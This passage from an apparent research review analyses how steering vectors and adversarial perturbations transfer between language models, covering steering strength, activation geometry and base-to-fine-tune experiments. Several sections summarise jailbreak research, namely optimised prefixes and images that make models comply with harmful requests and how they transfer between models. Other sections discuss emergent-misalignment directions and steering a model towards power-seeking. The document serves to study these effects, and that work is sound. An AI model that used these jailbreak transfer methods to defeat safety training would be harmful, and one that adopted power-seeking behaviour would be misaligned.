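| "happy" | 18% | 60% | 49% | 25% | 10% |
| "ecstatic" | 2% | 20% | 49% | 75% | 90% |

At α = 1, the steered model behaves exactly as it would after a joyful context. With overshooting, the output stays joyful, but the most distinctive joyful word replaces the common one. "Ecstatic" is ten times as likely after a joyful context as after a neutral one, while "happy" is only about three times as likely, and each unit of strength multiplies each word's relative odds by its own factor.

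Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this rise and fall for most tokens. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the words the model is currently likely to produce. Stronger steering raises that average until it passes the M of nearly every token, and each token loses probability once its M is below the average. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M than tokens within it, so those that rise at all peak at a lower strength. At some strengths, therefore, the target tokens are still gaining probability while the others are already losing it.

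The combined probability of the target concept always increases with strength, following an S-shaped curve. In this model, too much strength therefore reduces variety and relevance to the prompt, but the intended concept stays.

### The cost to the rest of the model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the overall damage by cross-entropy, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. For small α, they show that it rises by

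½ · (average variance of M) · α².

There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, where the curve is flat. Small pushes therefore do almost no damage, but doubling a small push quadruples the damage, and an 11% increase in strength raises the damage by about 23%.

The conclusion that steering always harms overall performance depends on the assumption of perfect training. Dimakopoulos and colleagues' fine-tuned models had lost knowledge, so their loss on questions about it was not at a minimum, and steering could improve their answers.

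For very large pushes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues return to a full transformer. The steering vector persists through the residual stream to the final normalisation step, which rescales the sum to a standard length. The contributions of the later layers stay bounded because those layers also normalise what they take in. As α grows, the vector crowds out everything else, and the logits approach

LN(v) · Wᵀ,

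where LN is the normalisation step and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The prompt no longer appears in this formula. The model gives the same prediction whatever the user wrote, and cross-entropy levels off because the output cannot become any less relevant.

For example, suppose the push is at right angles to the activation. If both have the same length, the original activation has a component of 0.71 in the normalised sum. That component falls to 0.10 if the push is ten times as long as the activation, and to 0.0125 if it is 80 times as long.

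In the source model, the words that dominate at extreme strength usually relate to the concept. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy, these words included "happiness", "laughter" and "ecstatic". In a receiver with unrelated coordinates, the same numbers would pass through a different W, so the words that dominate would have no particular connection to joy. Raising the strength would eventually change the output dramatically, but not towards joy.

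They checked their results on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models with up to 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, lying and medicine. As steering strength increased, the probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, while the probability of a few kept rising. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at large strengths.

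The S-shaped curve for concepts held up less well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had another language model judge whether sampled texts expressed the concept, and they describe the prediction as more often true than false. It sometimes failed because punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated, and sometimes because the judge made errors, such as counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Results were also weaker when they steered early layers. They always used each model's own vectors, so the experiments test the ceiling on strength but not transfer.

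### Pushing activations outside their normal range

The simplified model does not explain why strong steering so often produces repetitive or meaningless text. A common explanation is that a language model's activations occupy only a small region of the available space. Later layers learned to process activations from this region, often called the activation manifold, and may work badly when strong steering pushes activations outside it.

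Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They measured two things in a Gemma and a Qwen model, using pairs of answers of which one expressed a concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them, which falls when it drifts off topic or into nonsense. Let D(α) be a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the push carries the activation away from its normal region. Their formulas are

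preference = (β + aα) · D(α) + b,

utility = β′ · D(α) + b′,

where a measures how well the push is aligned with the concept, and the other letters are constants. For small pushes D is close to 1, so preference rises in a straight line and utility hardly changes. For larger ones D falls, which lowers utility and flattens the rise in preference. If D falls quickly enough, preference itself goes back down. Refusal did fall at the highest strength in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, which fits this account better than the simplified model, where the target concept never declines.

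The formulas fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this is weaker support than it sounds. D has separate constants for positive and negative pushes, which gives the preference formula nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also assumed that the normal region exists and did not measure how far any activation was from it.

More direct evidence comes from moving steered activations back towards their normal region. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a billion activations from Llama models to learn what normal activations look like. They then steered a model, added random noise to the steered activation and used the network to remove the noise. This moved the activation closer to normal while keeping most of the intended change. At the same steering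 effect, the text became more fluent in all three tests, which covered sentiment, personas and 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder. This suggests that leaving the normal region had made the text less fluent.

Luo and colleagues also observe that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Many interventions may therefore be near the edge of the normal region even without overshooting.

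### The sideways part can do harm

The sideways part of a badly aligned push uses up some of this limited room and may also do specific damage. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) looks for the directions in which a small change to a steering vector bends the model's response most sharply. These directions held only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, yet steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, on 53% to 100% of inputs. Removing them left the vector almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.974.

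At an alignment of 0.9, the sideways part holds 19% of the push's squared length. If it were spread evenly over thousands of directions, very little would fall on a few sharp ones. But fine-tuning does not change a model at random, and if it rotated the vector towards a sharp direction, a small misalignment could do more harm than we would expect from the cosine. The 1.11-fold increase in strength is therefore the least that could be enough.

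*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports results for six steering vectors at four strengths. At the highest strength, four of the vectors produced the target behaviour every time, with at most 1% of replies degenerate. The other two, which had the least effect at the lowest strength, produced 25% and 37% degenerate replies. Both results would be expected if more of these two vectors' length were perpendicular to the direction that produces the behaviour, but six vectors are too few to establish this, and the comparison did not measure their directions.

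### Straight pushes and curved paths

A straight push can leave the normal region even when it starts in exactly the right direction, because the region may be curved. If normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the push follows a tangent, the activation is only 0.005 outside the circle after a distance of 0.1, but 0.41 outside after a distance of 1 and 1.24 outside after 2. For short pushes, the gap grows with the square of the distance, so a curved region can look straight at low strength even though a large overshoot ends far outside it.

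Some concepts do have this shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in calendar order. They then moved activations from one day to another, in a straight line or along the loop. Along the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes favoured unrelated words partway.

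Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison with months, letters and ages, and measured how far the model's answers strayed from the probabilities it produces naturally. On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to those probabilities. However, all four concepts have an obvious order, and they leave open whether abstract concepts such as refusal have a similar structure.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested behaviours closer to those that interest safety researchers, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, in small Llama and Phi models. They estimated the shortest distance between pairs of activations along the normal region and divided it by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as evidence of curvature. This is inconclusive because they measured the straight line in the compressed coordinates of an auxiliary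 network, and stretching those coordinates would change the ratio even if the region were flat. Their steering results are more informative. A method that follows a curved path consistently did better than a straight push, and its advantage was larger where they had estimated more curvature.

In curved regions, overshooting in the source is a riskier way to prepare for an unknown receiver. It can still work for small pushes, because the straight line remains a good approximation.

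### Three predictions

The geometry gives the minimum strength a receiver needs, and the work on steering strength gives the maximum it can tolerate. Overshooting should help when the strength needed is above what was just enough in the source but below the receiver's maximum. Neither body of theory covers the whole problem, so the predictions below are inferences from combining them. For mapped transfer, θ is the angle that remains after translation.

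A modest overshoot should make transfer more reliable when the two models' directions are slightly misaligned or when the receiver has a higher threshold, as with the shifted boundaries of image classifiers. Armstrong and colleagues measured a refusal threshold of 0.8 activation lengths in Llama 3.1 8B. For a vector with an alignment of 0.9, that threshold would rise to about 0.89, and most of the benefit should come from the first small increase in strength.

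Their averages also suggest how much misalignment extra strength could make up for. The receivers' own directions reached 50% refusal at a strength of roughly 0.3, and their effect was already declining at 1.2. Strength could therefore be raised about fourfold at most, which would compensate for a cosine of about 0.25. This estimate is rough because the averages combine models with very different thresholds, and the sideways part would limit how far strength could be raised.

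When the two models' coordinates are unrelated, overshooting should fail. For Llama, an 80-fold increase would mean a push of 64 activation lengths, more than fifty times the largest push Armstrong and colleagues tried. Half of such pushes would act in the wrong direction, and the rest would overwhelm the prompt's effect. At any usable strength, a copied vector should do no better than a random vector of the same length. A clearly better result would be evidence that the coordinates are related.

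Finally, the benefit of extra strength should end once the receiver's output starts to degrade, even where the directions match well. For one vector in *Genesis Steering*, the success rate stayed at 97% between the two highest strengths while the share of degenerate replies rose from 2% to 25%. An experiment on overshooting therefore has to measure output quality as well as the target behaviour. It also has to test several strengths in each receiver, because the strength needed can differ between prompts, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests as one reason steering is unreliable.

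## Experiments with optimised perturbations: separately trained models against fine-tunes

Gupta and colleagues tested their prediction about mismatched coordinates on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models. They used optimised perturbations, which are changes adjusted step by step until the source model produces the wrong output.

### Ten classifiers with different random seeds

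Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other random choices in training. They then searched for universal perturbations, single changes that make a classifier mislabel many different images. Some perturbations changed the pixels, and others the activations at one inner layer. The researchers applied each perturbation unchanged to the other classifiers.

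The pixel perturbations fooled the other classifiers about as often as they fooled the source, or slightly less often. The inner-layer perturbations worked just as well on the source but mostly failed on the other classifiers. The classifiers had learned the same task, and the success of the pixel perturbations shows that they had similar weaknesses, so the inner-layer perturbations most likely failed because the classifiers' internal coordinates didn't match.

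Perturbations at layer 1 were an exception and transferred to some extent, possibly because the early layers of an image classifier keep the layout of the picture. A perturbation concentrated in the top left corner would then disturb that corner in every network, even if it disturbed different features there.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the budget, the maximum size of the perturbation. A larger budget made inner-layer perturbations more effective on the source but did not improve transfer. This is close to a direct test of overshooting, because it increases the strength in the source and measures the effect on other networks. If the other classifiers' boundaries had only been slightly farther away, as in the explanation for Carlini and Wagner's results, larger perturbations should have fooled more of them. Geometrically, we would expect no improvement if the source's direction were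 nearly perpendicular to the receiver's.

The test still differs from overshooting with a steering vector in a language model. Raising α only lengthens a fixed vector, while a larger perturbation budget also lets the optimiser choose a different direction, possibly one that exploits a quirk of the source model. A steering vector is less likely to depend on such quirks because it is an average over many prompts. Fooling a classifier requires only a wrong label, whereas a steering vector has to produce a particular behaviour in text. The ten classifiers each started from different weights, so the result is not evidence about whether overshooting transfers between a base model and its fine-tune.

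### Learned prefixes in language models

For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised continuous prefixes, also called soft prompts, to make a model comply with harmful requests. A continuous prefix is a series of extra vectors placed before the embeddings of the user's text, and these vectors do not have to correspond to any words. A second model rated the answers.

They first tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, grouped by the width of their vectors (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers). Because models in a group had the same width, they could copy a prefix directly from one to another, which gave 14 ordered pairs. Prefixes that worked on the source model almost always failed on the others.

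They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets, saving a checkpoint every 200 training steps up to 800. Including the starting model, this gave 13 closely related models. Prefixes now transferred consistently, both between checkpoints of one training run and between runs on different datasets. Many were as successful on the receiving model as on the source model.

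Shared coordinates may explain this result. Alternatively, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour so little that whatever works on one version works on the next. The classifiers help to separate these explanations because they also behaved alike, but they had unrelated starting weights and their inner-layer perturbations mostly failed to transfer.

The optimisation was unstable, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models. Success on the source model varied widely with the random seed, and a prefix that fails on its own source model provides little evidence about transfer. But the fine-tuning experiment had the same problem and still showed consistent transfer, so instability is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

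None of the language-model experiments varied the strength of the prefix. A modest overshoot should be most useful on the 13 related models, but many prefixes already transferred to them at full effect, which left little room for improvement.

### Measuring geometric alignment

Gupta and colleagues ran the same 100 texts through both models in each pair and compared the activations in two ways. Average cosine compares the two vectors for each text directly:

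average cosine = (1/100) Σᵢ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for text i. It is 1 if the vectors always point the same way and close to 0 if the coordinates are unrelated.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, first compares the texts with each other within each model. If the rows of A are the first model's activations, then K = AAᵀ is a 100 × 100 table that holds the dot product of every pair of texts. L = BBᵀ is the same table for the second model. CKA measures how well the tables match:

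CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL)),

where Tr(KL) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The score runs from 0 to 1.

| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Copied prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 13 related Llama models | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Transferred consistently |
| Independently developed, equal width | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost always failed |

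Some independent pairs therefore had a CKA almost as high as that of the fine-tunes, yet copied prefixes failed. This is possible because CKA ignores rotation. If the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, B = AQ, then BBᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, and CKA is exactly 1.

In the toy model from the previous section, the receiver that represented (2, 1) as (1, −2) has a CKA of 1 with the source but an average cosine of 0, and the copied push had no effect on it. High CKA is encouraging for mapped transfer because it suggests that a map between two models might exist, but direct transfer needs the coordinates themselves to match.

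The high CKA scores may also be partly an artefact of using only 100 texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper, shows that the uncorrected score depends heavily on the ratio of features to samples and can be far too high when features outnumber samples. The formula above has no correction for this. If two models' activations were independent random noise with 4,096 numbers each, 100 texts would give a CKA of about

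1 / (1 + 101/4,096) ≈ 0.98,

because the largest entries in both tables compare each text with itself. With 10,000 texts the score would fall to about 0.29. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to become stable when comparing vision models.

Real activations vary along far fewer directions than random noise, so their scores are inflated less. Some independent pairs scored only about 0.4. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, as is usual, so a large component common to all texts could raise the score further. A CKA of 0.99 from these 100 texts is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike.

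Average cosine separates the two groups much more clearly, but a high value does not guarantee transfer either. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the second number controls the behaviour, a perturbation that strengthens the behaviour in one model could weaken it in the other. Gupta and colleagues call both measures heuristic and say neither is proven sufficient to capture transfer. They present geometric alignment as one property that allows transfer and leave open whether there are others.

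### Why altered images failed to transfer between vision-language models

Altered images often transfer between classifiers, but two studies from 2024 found that they hardly transfer between vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain this difference.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests, and always succeeded on the model they had optimised against. The images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision component or the same language model. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group.

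Optimising for much longer did not help either. This is relevant to overshooting, but extra optimisation is only loosely equivalent to extra strength, because a perturbation can stop improving on the source model well before the optimisation ends.

Images transferred only between closely related models. Four models started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image optimised on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. In another test, images optimised on an early checkpoint had less effect on later checkpoints of the same model as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% baseline. A common origin therefore helps transfer, but later training can remove most of the benefit.

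Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same pattern with Chameleon, which was trained on images and text together from the start. Their best images raised the 7-billion-parameter source model's share of unsafe answers from 2.5% to 72.5%.

| Receiver | No altered image | Altered image from Chameleon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
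| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The difference for LLaVA-1.6 is one of the 80 test requests. The result for Chameleon-30B is harder to interpret because optimised text also had little effect there, reaching 6.3% at best, so that model may be difficult to influence by any means.

### Perturbing a different part of the model

Most of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a connector translates these into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them together with the text. Gupta and colleagues argue that the connector causes the failure to transfer, because each connector learns its own translation and so the same change to the pixels shifts each language model's activations differently.

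Their measurements fit this account. Just after the connector, no two models represented a set of test images similarly. By the language model's final layer, models built on the same language model represented them very similarly. Optimised text, which does not pass through the connector, transferred to other vision-language models in every attack they tried. Perturbations also transferred when they bypassed the connector and applied them directly to the language model's input vectors.

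The perturbation transferred even though the models' image vectors did not match at the point where it was applied. This is possible because transfer depends on how the later layers respond to the perturbation, and two models can respond alike even if their connectors usually supply different vectors. Models built on the same language model would probably respond alike, which would make this another case of transfer within a lineage.

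Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image optimisation might have too much freedom. They estimated that there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, but at most 10^100 text strings of the length used in a well-known attack. With so many images to choose from, the optimiser can easily find one that exploits a single model. The later results make this explanation less complete, because images optimised against classifiers also have enormous freedom and often transfer, and the continuous prefixes transferred among the Llama fine-tunes.

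In *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), image perturbations made with a method that targets the vision encoder transferred passably from BLIP2 to InstructBLIP, which has the same encoder, but failed on OpenFlamingo. This complicates the claim that sharing an encoder makes no difference. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests that transfer between different encoders also fails because they treat different regions of the same image as important. The connector is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle.

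### Strength does help predict transfer for text

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide evidence in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that inputs with a stronger effect on the source can also transfer better between language models. They gave 10,329 adversarial text inputs to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and sampled ten answers to each. They defined an input's strength as its average harmfulness score on the source and tested how well this predicted success on the receiver.

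Strength predicted transfer better when the two models were more similar. Transfer was never poor between highly similar models, though it was also good between some dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues made three source models more similar to their receivers, transfer improved, which suggests that similarity contributes to transfer.

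Their similarity measure tests whether two models place the same texts close together. Like CKA, it ignores rotation. That is reasonable for text inputs, because each model maps the words into its own coordinates. An activation vector copied from one model to another is not converted this way, so this kind of similarity would not be enough for it to transfer.

The comparison is also between different inputs rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same input. A strong input may transfer well because it exploits a weakness that many models share. If so, strength would be a sign of transferability rather than its cause. To show that overshooting works, an experiment would have to strengthen one intervention while keeping its direction fixed.

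### Evidence from 2026

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a version of Gupta and colleagues' work for ICLR 2026, extends the classifier experiments to ImageNet and again reports that perturbations of internal representations fail to transfer. It also reports that aligning the representation spaces restores transfer for images in vision-language models and internal perturbations in language models. If so, alignment can produce transfer as well as predict it.

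As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated or rebutted the experiments. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) relies on the alignment condition but does not retest it. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) likewise assumes that continuous prompts do not normally transfer between models.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides some independent evidence from a harmless task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained continuous prompts that help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. They then copied the prompts unchanged into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average accuracy score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while the original model scored 14.7 with the same prompts. By their calculation,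 the copied prompts closed about 17% of the gap between 9.9 and 14.7.

The average change is small because larger gains and losses partly cancel. The copied prompts improved the score on 13 of the 20 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and lowered it on the other seven, by 3.1. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the prompts help more often than they hurt. The scores also came from single training runs, and repeated runs varied by 20–28%. The 17% compares the receiver with the source rather than with a prompt trained on the receiver, so it is not a relative gain as defined earlier.

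## Experiments that copy steering vectors between a base model and its fine-tunes

Gupta and colleagues' optimised prefixes transferred among 13 Llama checkpoints, each trained for at most 800 steps from a common starting point. The fine-tunes that developers release have usually changed more than that. Several groups have still copied steering vectors between such models without modifying the vectors, for behaviours other than refusal. Most tested only one steering strength in the receiving model, so their results are better evidence about how well directions survive fine-tuning than about overshooting.

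### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for every layer, rewarding correct answers to math problems. It then inserted one model's vectors into another model from the same lineage. The table gives the relative gain, where 1 is the gain from the receiver's own vectors. The instruct models are fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the math models had further training on mathematics.

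| Receiver | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B math | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.74 | – | – |

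For example, the 7B base model averaged 12.0% on six mathematics tests without steering, 36.4% with its own vectors and 30.0% with the math model's vectors. The relative gain is (30.0 − 12.0) / (36.4 − 12.0), or 0.74. This figure is approximate because the unsteered score varied by almost six points between repeated evaluations.

Nine of the 14 transfers gave relative gains between 0.3 and 0.75, and the median was 0.34. The best transfer was from the 1.5B base model to its instruct version, which scored 23.2% with the copied vectors and 23.8% with its own. The worst, from the 7B math model to the 7B instruct model, had a relative gain of −0.34, although the copied vectors lowered the score by only one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%. Relative gain divides this change by the gain from the receiver's own vectors, which was only three points.

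In all three lineages, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruct model than the other way round. The angle between two models' directions is the same either way, so geometric alignment alone can't explain the difference. The receiving models may differ in how easily they can be steered, or the instruct models' vectors may depend on behaviour that instruction tuning strengthened.

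The vectors' gain in their source model was also a poor predictor of their gain in the model that received them. The Llama base model's vectors raised its own score by 8.3 points and the instruct model's score by 13.7. The 7B instruct model's vectors raised its own score by 3.1 points and the base model's score by 8.7.

All these tests fixed the steering strength at the length the vectors had reached in training. Because training maximised the source's reward, that length was probably close to the best one for the source, not beyond it. If the effect grew in proportion to strength, a relative gain of 0.36 would mean that the receiver needed a vector about 2.8 times as long. The same gain could equally mean that the copied direction was wrong for the receiver and that a longer vector would have done damage. Only a test at several strengths could distinguish between these explanations.

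### Prompt format and opening words

The Llama results also depended on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's question. For the table, the researchers gave the instruct model the same template as the base model, but they also tested it with the template from their main experiments.

| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | No steering | Base model's vectors | Its own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
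| Base model's template | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| Template from the main experiments | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% |

With the second template, the relative gain fell from 0.74 to about −0.01. Transfer from the instruct model to the base model also disappeared when the instruct model's vectors were trained with that template. Both tests used the same base and instruct weights, so a common origin is not enough for transfer. The base model's template seems to have hurt the instruct model's performance, and part of the 0.74 gain may have come from reversing that harm.

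A vector trained for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A vector that promotes a good opening word could help several related models even if they represent mathematical reasoning differently.

### Personas and self-reflection

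In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) copied steering vectors between Llama 2 fine-tunes. They optimised the vectors on Llama-2-7b-chat so that adding one made answers showing a chosen trait, such as seeking power or wealth, more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. With the power-seeking vector at its normal length, the model called the US presidency a coveted position but didn't say it wanted the job. With the vector doubled, it said it definitely did.

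Cao and colleagues then applied their vectors to two relatives of the source model. One was Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2 on conversations that users had shared. The other was a fine-tune of Llama-2-chat on Chinese instructions, made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cao and colleagues describe the transfer as strong in both cases, even though the vectors came from English text and the second model was answering in Chinese. They controlled the effect with a multiplier, but they do not discuss whether these models needed a larger one than the source.

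In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied self-reflection, a reasoning model's tendency to pause and check or reconsider its work. They found a direction for it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and pushed activations the opposite way to reduce unproductive reflection. They then used the same vector in two other models. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and includes SEAL, an earlier method of finding the direction.

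| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

SEAL averages the activations wherever a word such as "wait" suggests that the model is reflecting. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the source model from 541 of these points and found that 93.3% of them did not reliably produce reflection again. They built their vector from the 36 that did, and also removed components tied to the content of particular questions. With no increase in strength, the new vector beat SEAL's by 5.0 points in the source and by 5.0 and 6.0 points in the receivers, so the cleaner direction helped the receivers about as much as the source.

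Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared architecture and similar training data. Both receivers are also fine-tunes of the source model, so they probably inherited its activation-space coordinates. The experiment does not separate these explanations. We also can't calculate a relative gain without vectors extracted from the receivers.

The accuracy figures also depend on a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. When Zhuang and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,024, the source model's unsteered accuracy fell from 60.8% to 18.2%, so running out of tokens was a common cause of failure. The vector shortened Nemotron's answers from an average of 1,660 words to 1,147, so much of the improvement may have come from more answers finishing within the limit.

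Zhuang and colleagues varied the steering strength in the source model but not in the models that received the vector. In the source model, with the lower token limit, the new direction without the content correction gave 36.4% accuracy at half strength and 49.6% at full strength, the highest they tried. Accuracy was still rising at that point, so the vector they copied was not an overshoot and may have been too short even for the source model.

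### Do misaligned fine-tunes share a direction?

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. It is convenient for testing whether fine-tunes share directions, because researchers can fine-tune copies of one model on different material and compare the results.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that emergently misaligned fine-tunes converge on the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8. They also used one model's direction to suppress misalignment in others, according to Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona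 Subspace* (2026) also found a direction shared by separately trained fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for a chance comparison.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports an exception. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations made it less misaligned, but removing the code model's direction from them made it significantly more misaligned. This could happen if the medical model's activations had a component along the code model's direction that suppressed misalignment, because directional ablation would remove that component regardless of its effect.

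The training format may explain why the results differ. The same researchers found that misalignment dropped significantly when they switched the data format between advice and code, in either direction. Nadaf's three published fine-tunes were all trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so a direction they share might not control a model trained on bad code.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether misaligned fine-tunes also rely on the same attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved activations towards the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in every fine-tune. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%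 in the financial model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model.

They then copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another and measured how much higher the receiver's log-probability per token was for a set of misaligned answers than for aligned ones. The table, calculated from their averages, shows how much the copied outputs raised this difference, in thousandths, compared with the original model's outputs.

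| Receiver | Outputs from medical | Outputs from financial | Outputs from sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 57 | 58 | 55 |
| Financial model | 70 | 120 | 111 |
| Sports model | 81 | 109 | 100 |

All six transfers in the table worked in the expected direction. The relative gain, averaged prompt by prompt, ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The financial model's heads had about twice as much effect in their own model as the medical model's heads had in theirs (120 against 57). That advantage carried over to the sports model, where the financial outputs were still stronger than the medical ones, but not to the medical model. This is weak evidence about overshooting, because the outputs differ in direction as well as size and the averages cover only nine prompts.

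Nadaf did vary steering strength, but only in the model that the directions came from, so his experiment does not test transfer. He extracted a small set of directions from the original model by comparing its activations when the same text was presented as the words of a reckless speaker and of a careful one. When he added these directions to that model, the share of misaligned answers grew with strength and reached 45.4%, more than in the fine-tuned model he used for comparison. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

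### Why fine-tuning tends to preserve directions

Fine-tuning starts from a model whose layers already share a set of coordinates. Training does not favour rotating those coordinates, because a rotation would require matching changes throughout the model and would not improve its answers. This explains why a fine-tune keeps its base model's coordinates, but a copied steering vector works only if the receiving model also represents the same concepts along them.

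In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then used them to reconstruct activations in the chat versions of the same models. The share of variation that the autoencoders did not explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by only another 2–3% when the model changed from base to chat. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

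One possible explanation is that the two models produce almost identical activations. To check this, Galichin and colleagues gave both models the same text and selected the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9, which were 13–17% of the total depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the base model's dictionary captured much of what was specific to the chat model. But the overlap between the features active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean the active features were identical. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and seldom creates new ones.

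If that is right, a copied vector can work in a fine-tune even when the same situations no longer activate the corresponding features, because steering activates them directly. Finding the vector is harder because extraction compares activations that the model produces on its own. If fine-tuning has changed which features respond to a prompt, the same extraction method can give different directions in the two models. For refusal, for example, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B shared only 5 of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests.

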